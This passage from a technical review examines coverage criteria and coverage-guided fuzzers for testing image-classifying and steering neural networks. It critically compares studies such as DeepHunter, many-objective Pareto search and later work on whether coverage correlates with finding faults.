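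NPC also requires classes. *NPC* names regression, where the output is a number such as a steering angle, as a limitation and attributes it to relevance propagation. But Gerasimou and colleagues applied relevance propagation to the steering network Dave-2, so the more basic obstacle seems to be the sorting by class. Guo and colleagues suggest removing the division into classes and comparing a test with the training data as a whole. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, pose a separate problem because the number of steps, and therefore the length of any path, varies from one input to the next.

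## How does a test generator follow several signals at once?

Every coverage criterion can miss faults that another would expose, so a test generator may do better by following several. The simplest tools offer a choice of criteria but follow only one per run. To combine signals, a generator can keep every input that raises at least one signal, add the signals into a single score, or use a Pareto search. A Pareto search discards an input only if another is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one.

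### One criterion per run

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents a fuzzer for image classifiers with six interchangeable criteria. These are neuron coverage, four criteria from *DeepGauge* and bottom-k neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that rank among the k least active in their layer. The researchers ran the fuzzer separately for each criterion, although the abstract mentions multiple criteria that guide the tests from different perspectives, which could suggest a combination. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) describes a later version in which the user names one criterion on the command line.

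DeepHunter picks a batch of images from a pool, preferring the batches it has used least, and applies changes such as blur, noise or rotation to some of the images. If a change alters the network's answer, DeepHunter saves the image as a failed test. It puts the other altered images into a new batch and adds this batch to the pool if it raises coverage. Failed tests never enter the pool, so later images cannot inherit an error, unlike those in the fuzzing experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

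Almost every input produces new activation values, so a fuzzer needs a coarser test of novelty to avoid what Xie and colleagues call flooded feedback. They divide each neuron's range of values into equal buckets and discard an input if all its values fall into buckets that earlier inputs have reached. The idea comes from AFL, which similarly groups loop iteration counts into buckets.

The later version of DeepHunter records coverage in an array of zeros and ones, with an entry for each target, such as each section of each neuron. A programmer could combine several criteria with little extra code by joining their arrays and keeping any batch that turns a zero into a one. But every added criterion would give inputs another way to count as new, so the generator could again keep too many of them.

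In the main experiments, DeepHunter had 24 hours for each criterion on each of seven networks, from LeNet-1 with 52 neurons to ResNet-50 with about 94,000. The coverage figures below are averages over the networks, and the last column gives the total number of images that caused errors.

| Criterion | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after fuzzing | Images causing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
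| k-multisection coverage | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation coverage | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k neuron coverage | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The criteria with the largest rises in coverage did not produce the most errors. k-multisection coverage rose by 47 percentage points but led to fewer errors than top-k coverage, which rose by about four. The best criterion also depended on the network. On LeNet-4, neuron coverage led to the most errors, about 4,700, while k-multisection coverage led to only 600. On ResNet-20, neuron coverage led to none because it stopped rising after 24 batches. From then on, DeepHunter could only make single changes to the images it already had, and one mild change rarely caused an error.

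The failure on ResNet-20 is a good argument for combining signals. k-multisection coverage could still rise when neuron coverage had stalled, so a fuzzer that followed both would have kept adding batches. However, the figures for LeNet-4 suggest that small gains in k-multisection coverage, which are easy to find, could fill the pool with images that lead to few errors.

The criteria also produce different kinds of tests. Xie and colleagues generated tests that a fully trained LeNet-5 answered correctly and ran them on two versions from earlier stages of its training. The two versions had accuracies of 88.4% and 96.9% on tests generated with boundary coverage, a wider gap than the 95.4% and 97.7% on tests generated with neuron coverage. This suggests that the criteria complement each other, but counting errors separately for each criterion doesn't show how many they have in common. Combining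 the criteria would help most if they found mostly different errors.

A fuzzer's rule for picking the next seed can matter as much as its coverage feedback. In the later paper, Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4 for 2,000 rounds. It found 1,124 to 2,096 errors depending on the coverage criterion, and 390 without coverage guidance. When they kept neuron coverage and varied only the rule for picking seeds, it found 677 to 2,096. The two rules that favour the newest seeds did worst.

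### Any gain, a sum or a Pareto search

A small example shows how much the choice of design matters. Suppose a network has 10 neurons and the tester divides each neuron's training range into 100 sections. This gives 1,000 sections to cover, 20 boundary targets (one above and one below each neuron's range) and 10 strong-activation targets. A fuzzer has produced three candidate batches of a few images each. For each batch, the table gives the number of new targets it would cover under each criterion, the sum of these numbers, and the sum after dividing each number by its criterion's total number of targets.

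| Batch | Sections | Boundary targets | Strong-activation targets | Sum of counts | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.012 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 0.603 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.452 |

A fuzzer that accepts any gain keeps all three batches. This rule needs no weights and never discards a batch that makes progress on a difficult criterion, but it treats a batch that covers one new section the same as a batch that pushes four neurons out of their range.

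If the fuzzer adds up the counts, A scores higher, 12 to 11. If it adds up the shares, B scores higher, 0.603 to 0.012. Both sums favor some criteria over others. When a neuron exceeds its upper bound for the first time, it covers both a boundary target and a strong-activation target, which adds 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15 to the sum of shares. A new section adds only 0.001, so one such neuron adds as much as 150 new sections. If the tester used 1,000 sections per neuron instead of 100, it would add as much as 1,500. The number of sections per neuron therefore affects both the precision of the section criterion and its weight in the sum.

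A Pareto search avoids these weights. B is better than C on all three signals, so B dominates C, and the search drops C. A has more new sections than B but fewer new targets of the other two kinds, so neither dominates the other, and the search keeps both. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

A weakness of this method is that it compares how many targets each batch covers but ignores which ones. If none of the three neurons that C pushes above their range are among B's four, keeping both batches would cover seven of the ten strong-activation targets, while B alone covers four. A fuzzer can correct this by adding B to its pool and recalculating C's gains, but a single round of Pareto selection discards C.

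A Pareto search also becomes less selective with each added signal. If the signals were independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two signals, 1 in 4 with three and 1 in 32 with six. A search that used all of DeepHunter's criteria as objectives might therefore keep most candidates, much as the rule that accepts any gain does. The effect would probably be weaker in practice because real coverage signals are not independent.

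### A search with three objectives

The fullest study of Pareto search for coverage is *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, by Li, Wong, Liu and Zhao. Their generator is designed to maximise k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together. It searches for a good list of alterations to apply to a batch of images, rather than altering pixels directly.

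Each list has three parts. For example, the list (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4) describes changes to an image with three regions. The first three numbers select the first and third regions, the next three assign a type of change to each region, and the last three set the strength of each change. The first region gets a brightness change of strength 2, the third gets a contrast change of strength 4, and the second stays the same. The only other type of change is blur. Rotation and shifting are excluded because they might make the image unrecognisable.

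The generator also limits the total change, using the same rule as DeepHunter. If only a small share of the pixels differ from the original, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the brightness range.

The search uses SPEA2, an established evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 40 lists, applies them to the images and measures the three kinds of coverage. An archive holds up to 40 of the best lists. SPEA2 gives priority to lists that few others dominate and, among similar ones, to those in less crowded parts of the front. It then recombines and randomly changes the selected lists to produce the next generation, and repeats this 40 times. Altered images that raise coverage go back into the dataset, where the generator can select them again.

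Li and colleagues built two improved versions. The first uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games, to replace some of the lists that change several regions at once and exceed the limits. Each "move" chooses a region and then an alteration for it, and the search makes another move only if the last one raised coverage. Because the search is slow and helps less in later generations, the generator gradually uses it less often.

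The second version changes the archive by dividing the space of possible scores into subspaces and keeping the best lists in each. This preserves variety and requires fewer comparisons between lists.

### Do the criteria conflict?

Li and colleagues justify the Pareto search by arguing that the criteria conflict, because coverage of a neuron's boundary regions decreases as coverage of its main range increases. This cannot happen in a growing test suite, since targets covered by earlier tests stay covered when new tests are added. In their own results, all three scores rose together. On LeNet-4, the version with tree search raised k-multisection coverage from 39.6% to 89.2%, boundary coverage from 9.5% to 28.7% and strong activation coverage from 14.1% to 47.8%.

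The claim does hold for a single image, because each neuron's activation is either inside or outside its training range. If an image pushes four of ten neurons out of their ranges, it can cover at most six sections.

The signals can conflict when the number of images is fixed, but the conflict can be small. In the example with 10 neurons and 1,000 sections, 100 images produce 1,000 activations. To cover every section, each activation would have to fall into a different one, which would leave none for the 20 boundary targets. Two more images would provide enough activations for those targets. In practice, a generator needs far more images than this, and it is limited by the time it takes to find useful ones. A Pareto search is therefore a reasonable way to choose between candidate batches of the same size, even though coverage of the whole suite involves no trade-off.

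Two of the three objectives also overlap. If L is the number of neurons that the tests push below their lower bound, then

NBCov(T) = SNACov(T) / 2 + L / (2 × |N|)

When L is zero, boundary coverage is half of strong activation coverage, so the two rank all candidates in the same order. On LeNet-4, the final scores were 28.7% for boundary coverage and 47.8% for strong activation coverage, which implies that about 48% of the neurons exceeded their upper bound and about 10% fell below their lower bound. Strong activations thus account for roughly 24 of the 28.7 points of boundary coverage. The search's three objectives therefore amount to little more than two, and all of them treat neurons separately.

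### Better search or better seeds?

The experiments used three LeNet digit classifiers, a CIFAR-10 classifier and two large photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Each network has three coverage scores, so two methods can be compared on 18 scores. The baseline is DeepSmartFuzzer, which uses Monte Carlo tree search alone and follows one criterion per run. One experiment compared the basic search algorithms, and another compared the improved versions. Both included NSGA-III, another Pareto method.

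| Method | Experiment | Scores above the baseline | Scores below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEA2 | basic | 12 | 5 |
| NSGA-III | basic | 7 | 11 |
| SPEA2 with tree search | improved | 16 | 2 |
| SPEA2 with the new archive | improved | 8 | 10 |
| NSGA-III | improved | 5 | 13 |

In the basic experiment, SPEA2 reached higher coverage in most cases but NSGA-III did not, although Li and colleagues conclude that many-objective algorithms do. SPEA2's average lead was only 0.8 percentage points for k-multisection coverage, 0.5 for boundary coverage and 1.3 for strong activation coverage.

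Only the version that contains the baseline's own tree search was clearly ahead of the baseline. Its average lead was 5.2 points for k-multisection coverage and about 2.5 points for each of the other two. It also beat DeepHunter and TensorFuzz on all 18 scores, though these tools alter images at random and finish sooner. The gains in the paper's abstract, about 12% on VGG-16 and 40% on the LeNet networks, are larger because they are increases over the initial seeds, not leads over other tools.

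Seed selection had an effect of its own. In a separate experiment, the group kept DeepSmartFuzzer's search and changed only the way it picks images. The new rule gives an image the selection probability

P = (1 − r/R) × P1 + (r/R) × P2

where r is the current round and R the total number of rounds. P1 falls each time the fuzzer selects the image, and P2 depends on the latest gain in coverage. The rule is thus itself a weighted sum, and its weights shift from rarely used images to those that bring new coverage. P2 also becomes more sensitive to small gains. With 16 rounds, a gain of 0.01 gives a P2 of about 0.01 in the first round and 0.76 in the last.

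This rule gave the best result on 15 of the 18 scores, ahead of random selection and of a method that samples from clusters of similar images. It reached 86.1% k-multisection coverage on LeNet-1, compared with 79.9% for random selection, and 50.9% on VGG-16, compared with 46.8%.

These scores cast doubt on how much the Pareto search contributes. The networks had the same initial coverage in the seed experiment and the improved-search experiment, and the standard DeepSmartFuzzer's scores differed by less than 2.5 points for every network except the CIFAR-10 classifier. On the other five networks, DeepSmartFuzzer with the new seed rule scored higher than SPEA2 with tree search in 10 of 15 cases. On VGG-16, it scored higher on all three criteria, including boundary coverage (21.7% to 17.4%). The new framework's description includes the same seed rule, so part of its lead over the standard tool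 may come from better seeds.

The comparison is not fully controlled, so it does not isolate the effect of combining criteria. That would require running SPEA2 with the same seeds and time budget, first with one objective and then with all three.

The published comparison of running times is unfair to the Pareto search, which produces a single suite that scores well on all three criteria, while DeepSmartFuzzer needs a separate run for each. Li and colleagues count only the longest of those runs. By that measure, the many-objective versions took up to 250 minutes longer on VGG-19, and NSGA-III needed almost 800 minutes. A tester who wants all three kinds of coverage would need all three DeepSmartFuzzer runs, and the Pareto search might be faster than their combined time.

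The final experiment counted adversarial examples among 1,024 generated images per network. The many-objective tool found more than any competitor on four of the six networks, whichever criterion the competitor used. Its lead over DeepSmartFuzzer's best run was small on the large networks, at 547 to 531 on VGG-16 and 535 to 517 on VGG-19. On the other two networks, a competitor using a single criterion found more. DeepSmartFuzzer found 676 on the CIFAR-10 classifier with strong activation coverage, compared with the many-objective tool's 662, and DeepHunter found 101 on LeNet-1 with k-multisection coverage, compared with 87. Following three criteria at once gave results close to the best single criterion's, which is useful when the tester does not know in advance which criterion will be best.

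### Coverage together with a second aim

An error signal depends on the network's answer, so it adds information that coverage lacks. In 2017, DeepXplore combined the two in a weighted sum. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Zhang and Sato instead treat disagreement and neuron coverage as separate objectives and use NSGA-II, a Pareto method, so they do not have to decide how much weight to give each.

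Hu and colleagues pair a coverage criterion with the network's prediction loss, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class. The loss, unlike a count of wrong answers, changes before the network's answer does, so it can guide the search towards an error. DLFuzz makes very small changes to an image to activate more neurons, then checks whether the network's answer has changed.

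Finding errors and increasing coverage can compete. When Pei and colleagues switched on DeepXplore's coverage term, the tool found fewer disagreements but more varied images. A generator that follows only the error signal may return to the same weakness repeatedly. An image can also be close to an error without activating new neurons, or activate new neurons while the network remains confident and correct. This competition is a better reason for a Pareto search than the supposed conflict between coverage criteria.

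### Two fuzzers from 2026

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, combine neuron coverage with violations of a stated property. In their experiments, the property is that a classifier's answer stays the same for every image within given limits around an original. The fuzzer keeps an altered image if it activates a new neuron or violates the property. It then assigns the image an energy, which determines how often it will serve as a seed:

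e = max(10q + 100v, 0.1)

Here q is 1 if the image activates at least one new neuron, and v is 1 if the image violates the property. Each is 0 otherwise. The design accepts an image for either reason and uses a weighted sum to choose the next seed. An image that violates the property without adding coverage is ten times as likely to be the next seed as an image that only adds coverage. The value of q is the same whether an image activates one new neuron or a thousand.

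The fuzzer processes a batch of images at once and adjusts the size of each alteration to that image's own limits. It reached up to 40 times the throughput of a version that handles one input at a time, and found four times as many violations in the same time. Zhang and Sui attribute the higher throughput mainly to batching, so it is not evidence for their mix of signals.

Batching also makes the coverage signal less selective. The algorithm first determines which neurons the whole batch has newly activated, then adds every image that activated any of them to the pool. If 50 images activate the same new neuron, all 50 enter the pool, whereas a fuzzer that handles images one by one would keep only the first for activating that neuron. Images that violate the property also become seeds, so the number of violations may overstate the number of separate faults, as in the experiment by Yuan and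 colleagues.

Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues (2026), in *AdapFuzzer*, use more kinds of feedback. They first build a varied pool by sampling 20 candidate images at a time and adding the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the pool. A separate neural network, trained to recognise differences between images, supplies the distances. During fuzzing, each seed s receives the priority

P(s) = (ω_c × C_new(s) + ω_f × F_unique(s)) × exp(−λ × age(s))

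C_new(s) is the seed's recent contribution to new coverage, F_unique(s) reflects how often it triggered distinct faults, and the last factor lowers the priority of older seeds. This is again a weighted sum, so a seed's priority depends on how much a fault counts relative to a newly covered neuron. The paper's table of key parameters doesn't list values for ω_c and ω_f.

AdapFuzzer also adjusts how it alters images. It creates new tests with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces altered images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. If recent tests are too similar, a controller changes the generator's training objective to encourage variety. If too few tests cause errors, according to the paper's text, the controller should put more emphasis on fooling the tested network. The published algorithm instead raises the weight of the term that penalises large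 alterations, which should make errors rarer.

AdapFuzzer reached higher neuron coverage than four competitors on all six networks, for example 74.5% against at most 61.4% on LeNet-4. It also generated the most adversarial examples on five of the networks. On VGG-16, however, the table lists an average of 20.5 adversarial examples for AdapFuzzer and between 111.1 and 211.3 for the others, although the text describes a general advantage. The text also gives VGG-16's neuron coverage as 35%, but the table gives 30.5%. Because AdapFuzzer changes the seeds, the alterations and the feedback together, its overall lead does not show how much the combined priority score contributes.

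Both fuzzers use other feedback besides coverage, but the coverage they measure is still plain neuron coverage. Once it stops rising, only the other feedback can guide the search. Dan and colleagues seem aware of this limitation and propose complementing neuron coverage with semantic criteria, based on the network's behaviour or on concepts that people can interpret. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that coverage of isolated neurons may not capture all of a network's logic, and call for new criteria.

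## Do richer or combined signals find more faults?

A recommendation to use coverage for testing neural networks can rest on any of three claims, each of which needs a different experiment. Comparing finished test suites shows whether those with higher coverage contain more tests that reveal faults. Switching off a generator's coverage guidance shows whether the guidance helps it find more faults. Removing one signal at a time shows whether several coverage signals together find more faults than the best one alone. A positive result for one claim does not establish the others. For example, coverage might be higher in suites with many errors and still be a poor guide, because a generator can raise it without finding errors.

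### Suite size and adversarial examples

Suite size may explain part of the rise in coverage when Ma and colleagues and Kim, Feldt and Yoo added adversarial examples to a test set. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the problem in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. On LeNet-5, 5,000 test digits gave a k-multisection coverage of 61.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial digits raised it to 65.9%, but adding 5,000 ordinary digits instead raised it to 68.8%, so the increase from adversarial digits is not, on its own, good evidence that the criterion responds to errors.

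The remedy is to compare suites of equal size. Suite size matters for conventional software too. Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and test effectiveness in Java programs after controlling for it.

Adversarial examples are a second source of confusion. Accurate networks make few mistakes on ordinary data (LeNet-5 gets about 130 of the 10,000 test digits wrong), so most studies use attacks to produce more. These errors are real, but a small, deliberate change was enough to cause them, which may not be true of ordinary mistakes. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl contrast a network that mistakes a mule for a donkey with one that mistakes a donkey for a cat because of an adversarial change to the image. They argue that the two weaknesses need separate tests, just as ordinary software needs both functional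 tests and attempts to break in.

As in the fuzzing experiments described earlier, many wrong answers may come from a single fault. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate errors by cause, because that would take a huge amount of manual work.

### Does higher coverage go with more errors?

Yan and colleagues tested the link on ten pairs of networks and datasets: six image classifiers, two steering networks, a spoken-word classifier and a newsgroup-text classifier. For each pair and each type of attack, they assembled 500 suites of 800 inputs. The share of inputs that caused errors varied at random between 0% and 70%, and every classifier's suites contained all of its classes. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between coverage and the share of errors. The correlation is 1 if suites with more errors always have higher coverage, −1 if they always have lower coverage,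 and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

Structural criteria, which count neurons, sections or combinations of neurons, mostly did badly. In 23 of the 24 pairings of image classifier and attack, k-multisection coverage fell as errors became more common, and in ten of them the correlation was below −0.9. The errors pushed activations towards the ends of each neuron's range, so more tests landed in the same few sections. Top-k neuron coverage had a correlation above 0.4 in only 10% of all cases.

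More elaborate structural criteria were also unreliable. Correlations for importance-driven coverage ranged from −0.78 to 0.45 on the image classifiers, although they reached 0.83 on speech and 0.84 on text. In a smaller experiment with 200 test suites for VGG-16, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54.

The correlation between coverage and errors could change sign depending on how the researchers produced the errors. On one steering network, neuron coverage had a correlation of 0.65 with errors caused by dark patches on the image and −0.76 with errors caused by changes in lighting. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage looked best with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that changes the whole image in one step. Yan and colleagues suspect that this attack produces images farther from natural ones, some of them irrelevant as tests. Such images easily push neurons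 outside the range of values seen in training, so the positive correlation may mean little.

Surprise coverage did much better. The density-based version had a correlation above 0.4 in 21 of the 24 image cases, and the distance-based version did in 17. The two versions did poorly on different networks. On VGG-16, the density-based version's correlation was only 0.18 to 0.26 for three of the four attacks, while the distance-based version's was above 0.9 for all four. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, the density-based version's correlation was between 0.51 and 0.81, but the distance-based version's was always negative.

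These good results depend partly on the researchers setting the upper limit of the surprise range at the highest surprise of any test input, so that every image counted. When they lowered the limit for a ResNet-20 classifier in steps, excluding the most surprising 2% to 10% of inputs, the correlation fell at each step. Such a filter removes both irrelevant images and genuine errors. The result is also less novel than it seems, because Kim, Feldt and Yoo had already shown that adversarial images tend to have high surprise. Ordinary images probably fall mostly in the lower buckets, so each adversarial image has a good chance of filling a new one.

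Evidence from natural errors is less favourable to structural coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma, Xu and Cao found no correlation between a test suite's coverage and its number of misclassified natural inputs. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner summarise that paper as arguing that structural criteria may be too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural mistakes, which are rare.

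According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Dong and colleagues examined 100 image classifiers to see whether coverage was related to robustness. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, and the CLEVER score, which estimates how large an input change the network can withstand. Neither score depends on a particular test suite. Networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and retraining that increased coverage did not necessarily make them more robust.

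Coverage scores are also hard to compare between networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage on ten networks with 5 to 54 layers, using the standard test images. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage rose from 24% to 67% between the 5-layer and 7-layer LeNet classifiers. It fell from 48% to 42% between the 11-layer and 19-layer VGG networks, and from 75% to 59% between the 21-layer and 54-layer ResNets. The paper concludes that coverage decreases with depth, but its LeNet figures contradict this.

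The activation function can have an even larger effect. Byun and colleagues point out that a single input can bring neuron coverage close to 100% if the neurons use a sigmoid, whose output is always above 0, and the threshold is 0. A score of 70% may therefore be low for one network and high for another, regardless of how good the tests are.

### Coverage and the variety of a suite

Some structural criteria reflect how varied a suite is, even when they do not reflect how many errors it contains. In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues kept each suite's size at 800 and its share of errors at 50%, but varied the number of classes from a tenth of the total to all of them. In a third, they again varied the share of errors but drew each suite from only a tenth of the classes, which for a digit classifier is a single digit.

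The table gives the correlations for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. The errors came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer.

| Criterion | Share of errors, all digits | Number of digits covered | Share of errors, one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
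| k-multisection coverage | −0.94 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Importance-driven coverage | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.75 | −0.43 |
| Surprise coverage, density-based | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

The first and last columns plausibly differ because an error raises coverage more when the suite contains few classes. If a suite contains only eights, an eight that the network mistakes for a three will activate neurons that usually respond to threes, and coverage rises. If the suite already contains ordinary threes, the same error adds little coverage. Yan and colleagues conclude that structural coverage can help find errors when the tester starts from a few classes.

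The pattern was less clear on VGG-16, where k-multisection coverage and importance-driven coverage correlated negatively with the share of errors even in the suites with few classes. The figures in the middle column are also less precise than they look, because each is based only on the median coverage at ten levels of variety. A correlation of 0.99 means that coverage rose at almost every step, but the rises may have been small, and coverage levelled off as the number of classes grew.

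Counting classes is also a crude measure of variety. A tester who wants every class in a suite can check the labels or the network's predictions without recording neuron activity. Neuron coverage would be more useful if it revealed variety within a class, such as different ways of writing a seven. Yan and colleagues suggest measuring this in future work.

### Does pursuing coverage lead to more errors?

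In its developers' own evaluation, DeepHunter found more errors with coverage guidance than without it, but independent studies have mostly been less favourable.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, made neuron coverage an explicit goal of two adversarial attacks. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a change δ to the input x that minimises

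c × L(x + δ) + size(δ) + λ × Σ D(layer)

Here L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and size(δ) is the largest change to any pixel. D measures how far a layer's activations are from being equal, and the sum runs over the layers the researchers target. Making the activations more equal pulls inactive neurons up towards the layer's average, which raises neuron coverage. The constant c weights the error term, and λ weights the coverage term. The researchers varied λ from 0, which removes the coverage term, to 100,000.

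The study generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks and measured neuron coverage at four thresholds. With two attacks, this gave 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, but the results give no value for eight of them. Only two were positive and strong (above 0.7), and both came from the same digit classifier. Another 33 were negative, though most correlations, positive or negative, were weak. The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 53% when the term's weight, λ, was 1, and to 35% when it was 100,000.

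The images also tended to become less natural as coverage rose, according to two automatic measures of realism. This happened in 44 of the 64 results, and only one result strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images. In 21 of 64 cases, answers were less evenly spread over the classes when coverage was higher. Some classes have higher neuron coverage to begin with, so a search for coverage pushes images towards them.

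This last result is compatible with the finding by Yan and colleagues that suites with more classes have higher coverage. Adding classes to a suite activates more neurons, but for a generator designed to activate more neurons, there may be easier ways to do so than producing more classes.

The experiment is weaker evidence against coverage-guided fuzzing, because the added term rewards each image for activating many neurons at once, while a fuzzer can build up coverage from many images that each activate different neurons. The coverage term also competes with the error term for the same small change to the image, so some loss of success is likely. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar drawback.

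S. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), a different group from Yan and Chen's, used the fuzzer DeepHunter to generate altered training images. They kept the images that caused errors and raised coverage, then retrained the network on growing sets of them. Higher coverage did not consistently produce better networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which repeated the study with a larger network and an added dataset of satellite images.

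As a control, Yang and colleagues also compared networks retrained on images that caused errors and raised coverage with networks retrained on images that caused errors without raising coverage. None of eleven measures of quality differed significantly between the two groups, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. This result doesn't support using coverage to decide which errors to retrain on, though a larger experiment might detect a difference.

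Both groups found that gradient attacks, which use the network's own gradients to move an image towards an error, produced a higher share of wrong answers than DeepHunter. The difference was significant in the replication (p < 0.001). The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because DeepHunter also alters images at random rather than towards an error. A fairer control would be DeepHunter with the same alterations and its coverage check switched off.

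The methods appear to find different weaknesses, however. Training a network to resist gradient attacks lowered its accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). S. Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can also rotate and blur images, which gradient attacks cannot do. Yang and colleagues tested this by limiting DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels, but the training still did not protect the network. It is unclear whether coverage guidance is responsible for finding these weaknesses, because random alterations without a coverage check might also reveal them.

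Pavlitskaya and colleagues came closer to testing without coverage. They tested YOLOv3, a network that marks objects in images, on finding people in crowded scenes. They counted an altered image as a bug if the network's precision was sufficiently lower on it than on the original. In some runs, the altered image also had to produce higher neuron, boundary or strong activation coverage than the original. They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the network.

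Retraining improved precision by an average of 26% to 64% in relative terms, depending on the type of robustness, but requiring higher coverage brought no detectable benefit. The study extends the negative findings from classification to a more practical task. Coverage might still help if used differently, because the study's rule compares each altered image only with its own original. The rule can accept an image that activates more neurons than its original even if earlier tests have already activated all of them, while a fuzzer that tracks the coverage of the whole suite would reject it.

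Yan and colleagues provide limited favourable evidence. They used neuron coverage to guide test generation for LeNet-5, with 200 seed images, up to 50 steps and ten repetitions. The generator found more errors when the seeds came from fewer classes, as the team's correlations had suggested. But they don't report a run without coverage guidance, so a generator that ignores coverage might show the same pattern.

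### Natural failures and the network's own uncertainty

Byun and colleagues used test pools of independently collected images and images with corruptions such as noise or changed brightness, but no adversarial examples. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: classifying digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car. They then went through each pool in a random order, the same for every criterion, and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a limit of 10,000. This method selects tests from a pool instead of generating new ones, but it still checks whether a coverage signal leads the tester to more failures than chance.

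Besides neuron, k-multisection, boundary and distance-based surprise coverage, they tested their own criterion, manifold combination coverage. It uses a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress each image into seven numbers that summarise its visible features. They divided the range of each number into five or six parts, each containing the same amount of training data, which gives 5^7 = 78,125 or 6^7 = 279,936 combinations of parts. The tests should cover as many of these combinations as possible. The criterion doesn't depend on the internals of the tested network, so a tester can reuse it after retraining that network.

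The researchers also ranked images by the network's uncertainty, a technique they call test prioritisation. For classifiers, they used the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06 (using natural logarithms). The steering networks don't output class probabilities, so the researchers measured how much the output varied when they switched off random neurons.

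The table shows the paper's failure scores for two of the three network designs. "Uncertainty with coverage" means the tester goes through the images from most to least uncertain and keeps those that raise coverage. For this method, the table shows the best result that any coverage criterion achieved.

| Task and network | Random | Surprise coverage | Manifold coverage, six parts | Uncertainty alone | Uncertainty with coverage |
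|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.071 | 0.410 | 0.306 |
| Digits, ResNet-32 | 0.110 | 0.266 | 0.076 | 0.409 | 0.349 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.245 | 0.232 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.112 | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.433 | 0.414 |
| Steering, LeNet | 0.160 | – | 0.467 | 0.656 | 0.599 |
| Steering, ResNet-32 | 0.171 | – | 0.400 | 0.557 | 0.410 |

The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The paper defines the score as the share of selected tests that reveal a failure, yet random selection scores only 0.114 on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies 31.1% of its test images. Neuron coverage scored below 0.04 on every classifier, probably because selection by neuron coverage soon stopped adding images and the small suites were scored as if they were full. The few images it selected revealed failures at a high rate.

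Surprise coverage again did well on digits, scoring roughly twice as high as random selection, but its advantage on CIFAR-10 was smaller and disappeared on LeNet. On both classification tasks, no purely structural criterion was meaningfully better than chance.

The steering results were more favourable. The test images came from different driving conditions than the training images. Boundary and k-multisection coverage beat random selection in most cases, and manifold coverage did better still. A criterion that favours inputs that differ from the training data may therefore be useful when a network has to work in a new environment.

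Uncertainty alone found the most failures in all nine networks. Adding any of the coverage criteria lowered the score, because the coverage check discards uncertain images that resemble those already selected, even if the network gets them wrong. But prioritisation needs a pool larger than the tester can label, and it doesn't measure how thoroughly a suite has tested the network.

Adding coverage did help in other ways. For LeNet on digits, Byun and colleagues measured how closely the classes in a suite matched those in the training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Uncertainty alone scored 0.835, and adding manifold coverage with six parts raised this to 0.869, while the failure score dropped from 0.410 to 0.272. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 96.5% after retraining on uncertain images and 97.0% when neuron coverage was added. This accuracy gain is small and did not appear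 consistently in other networks, but it fits the idea that a suite with fewer failures can be more useful if those failures have more varied causes.

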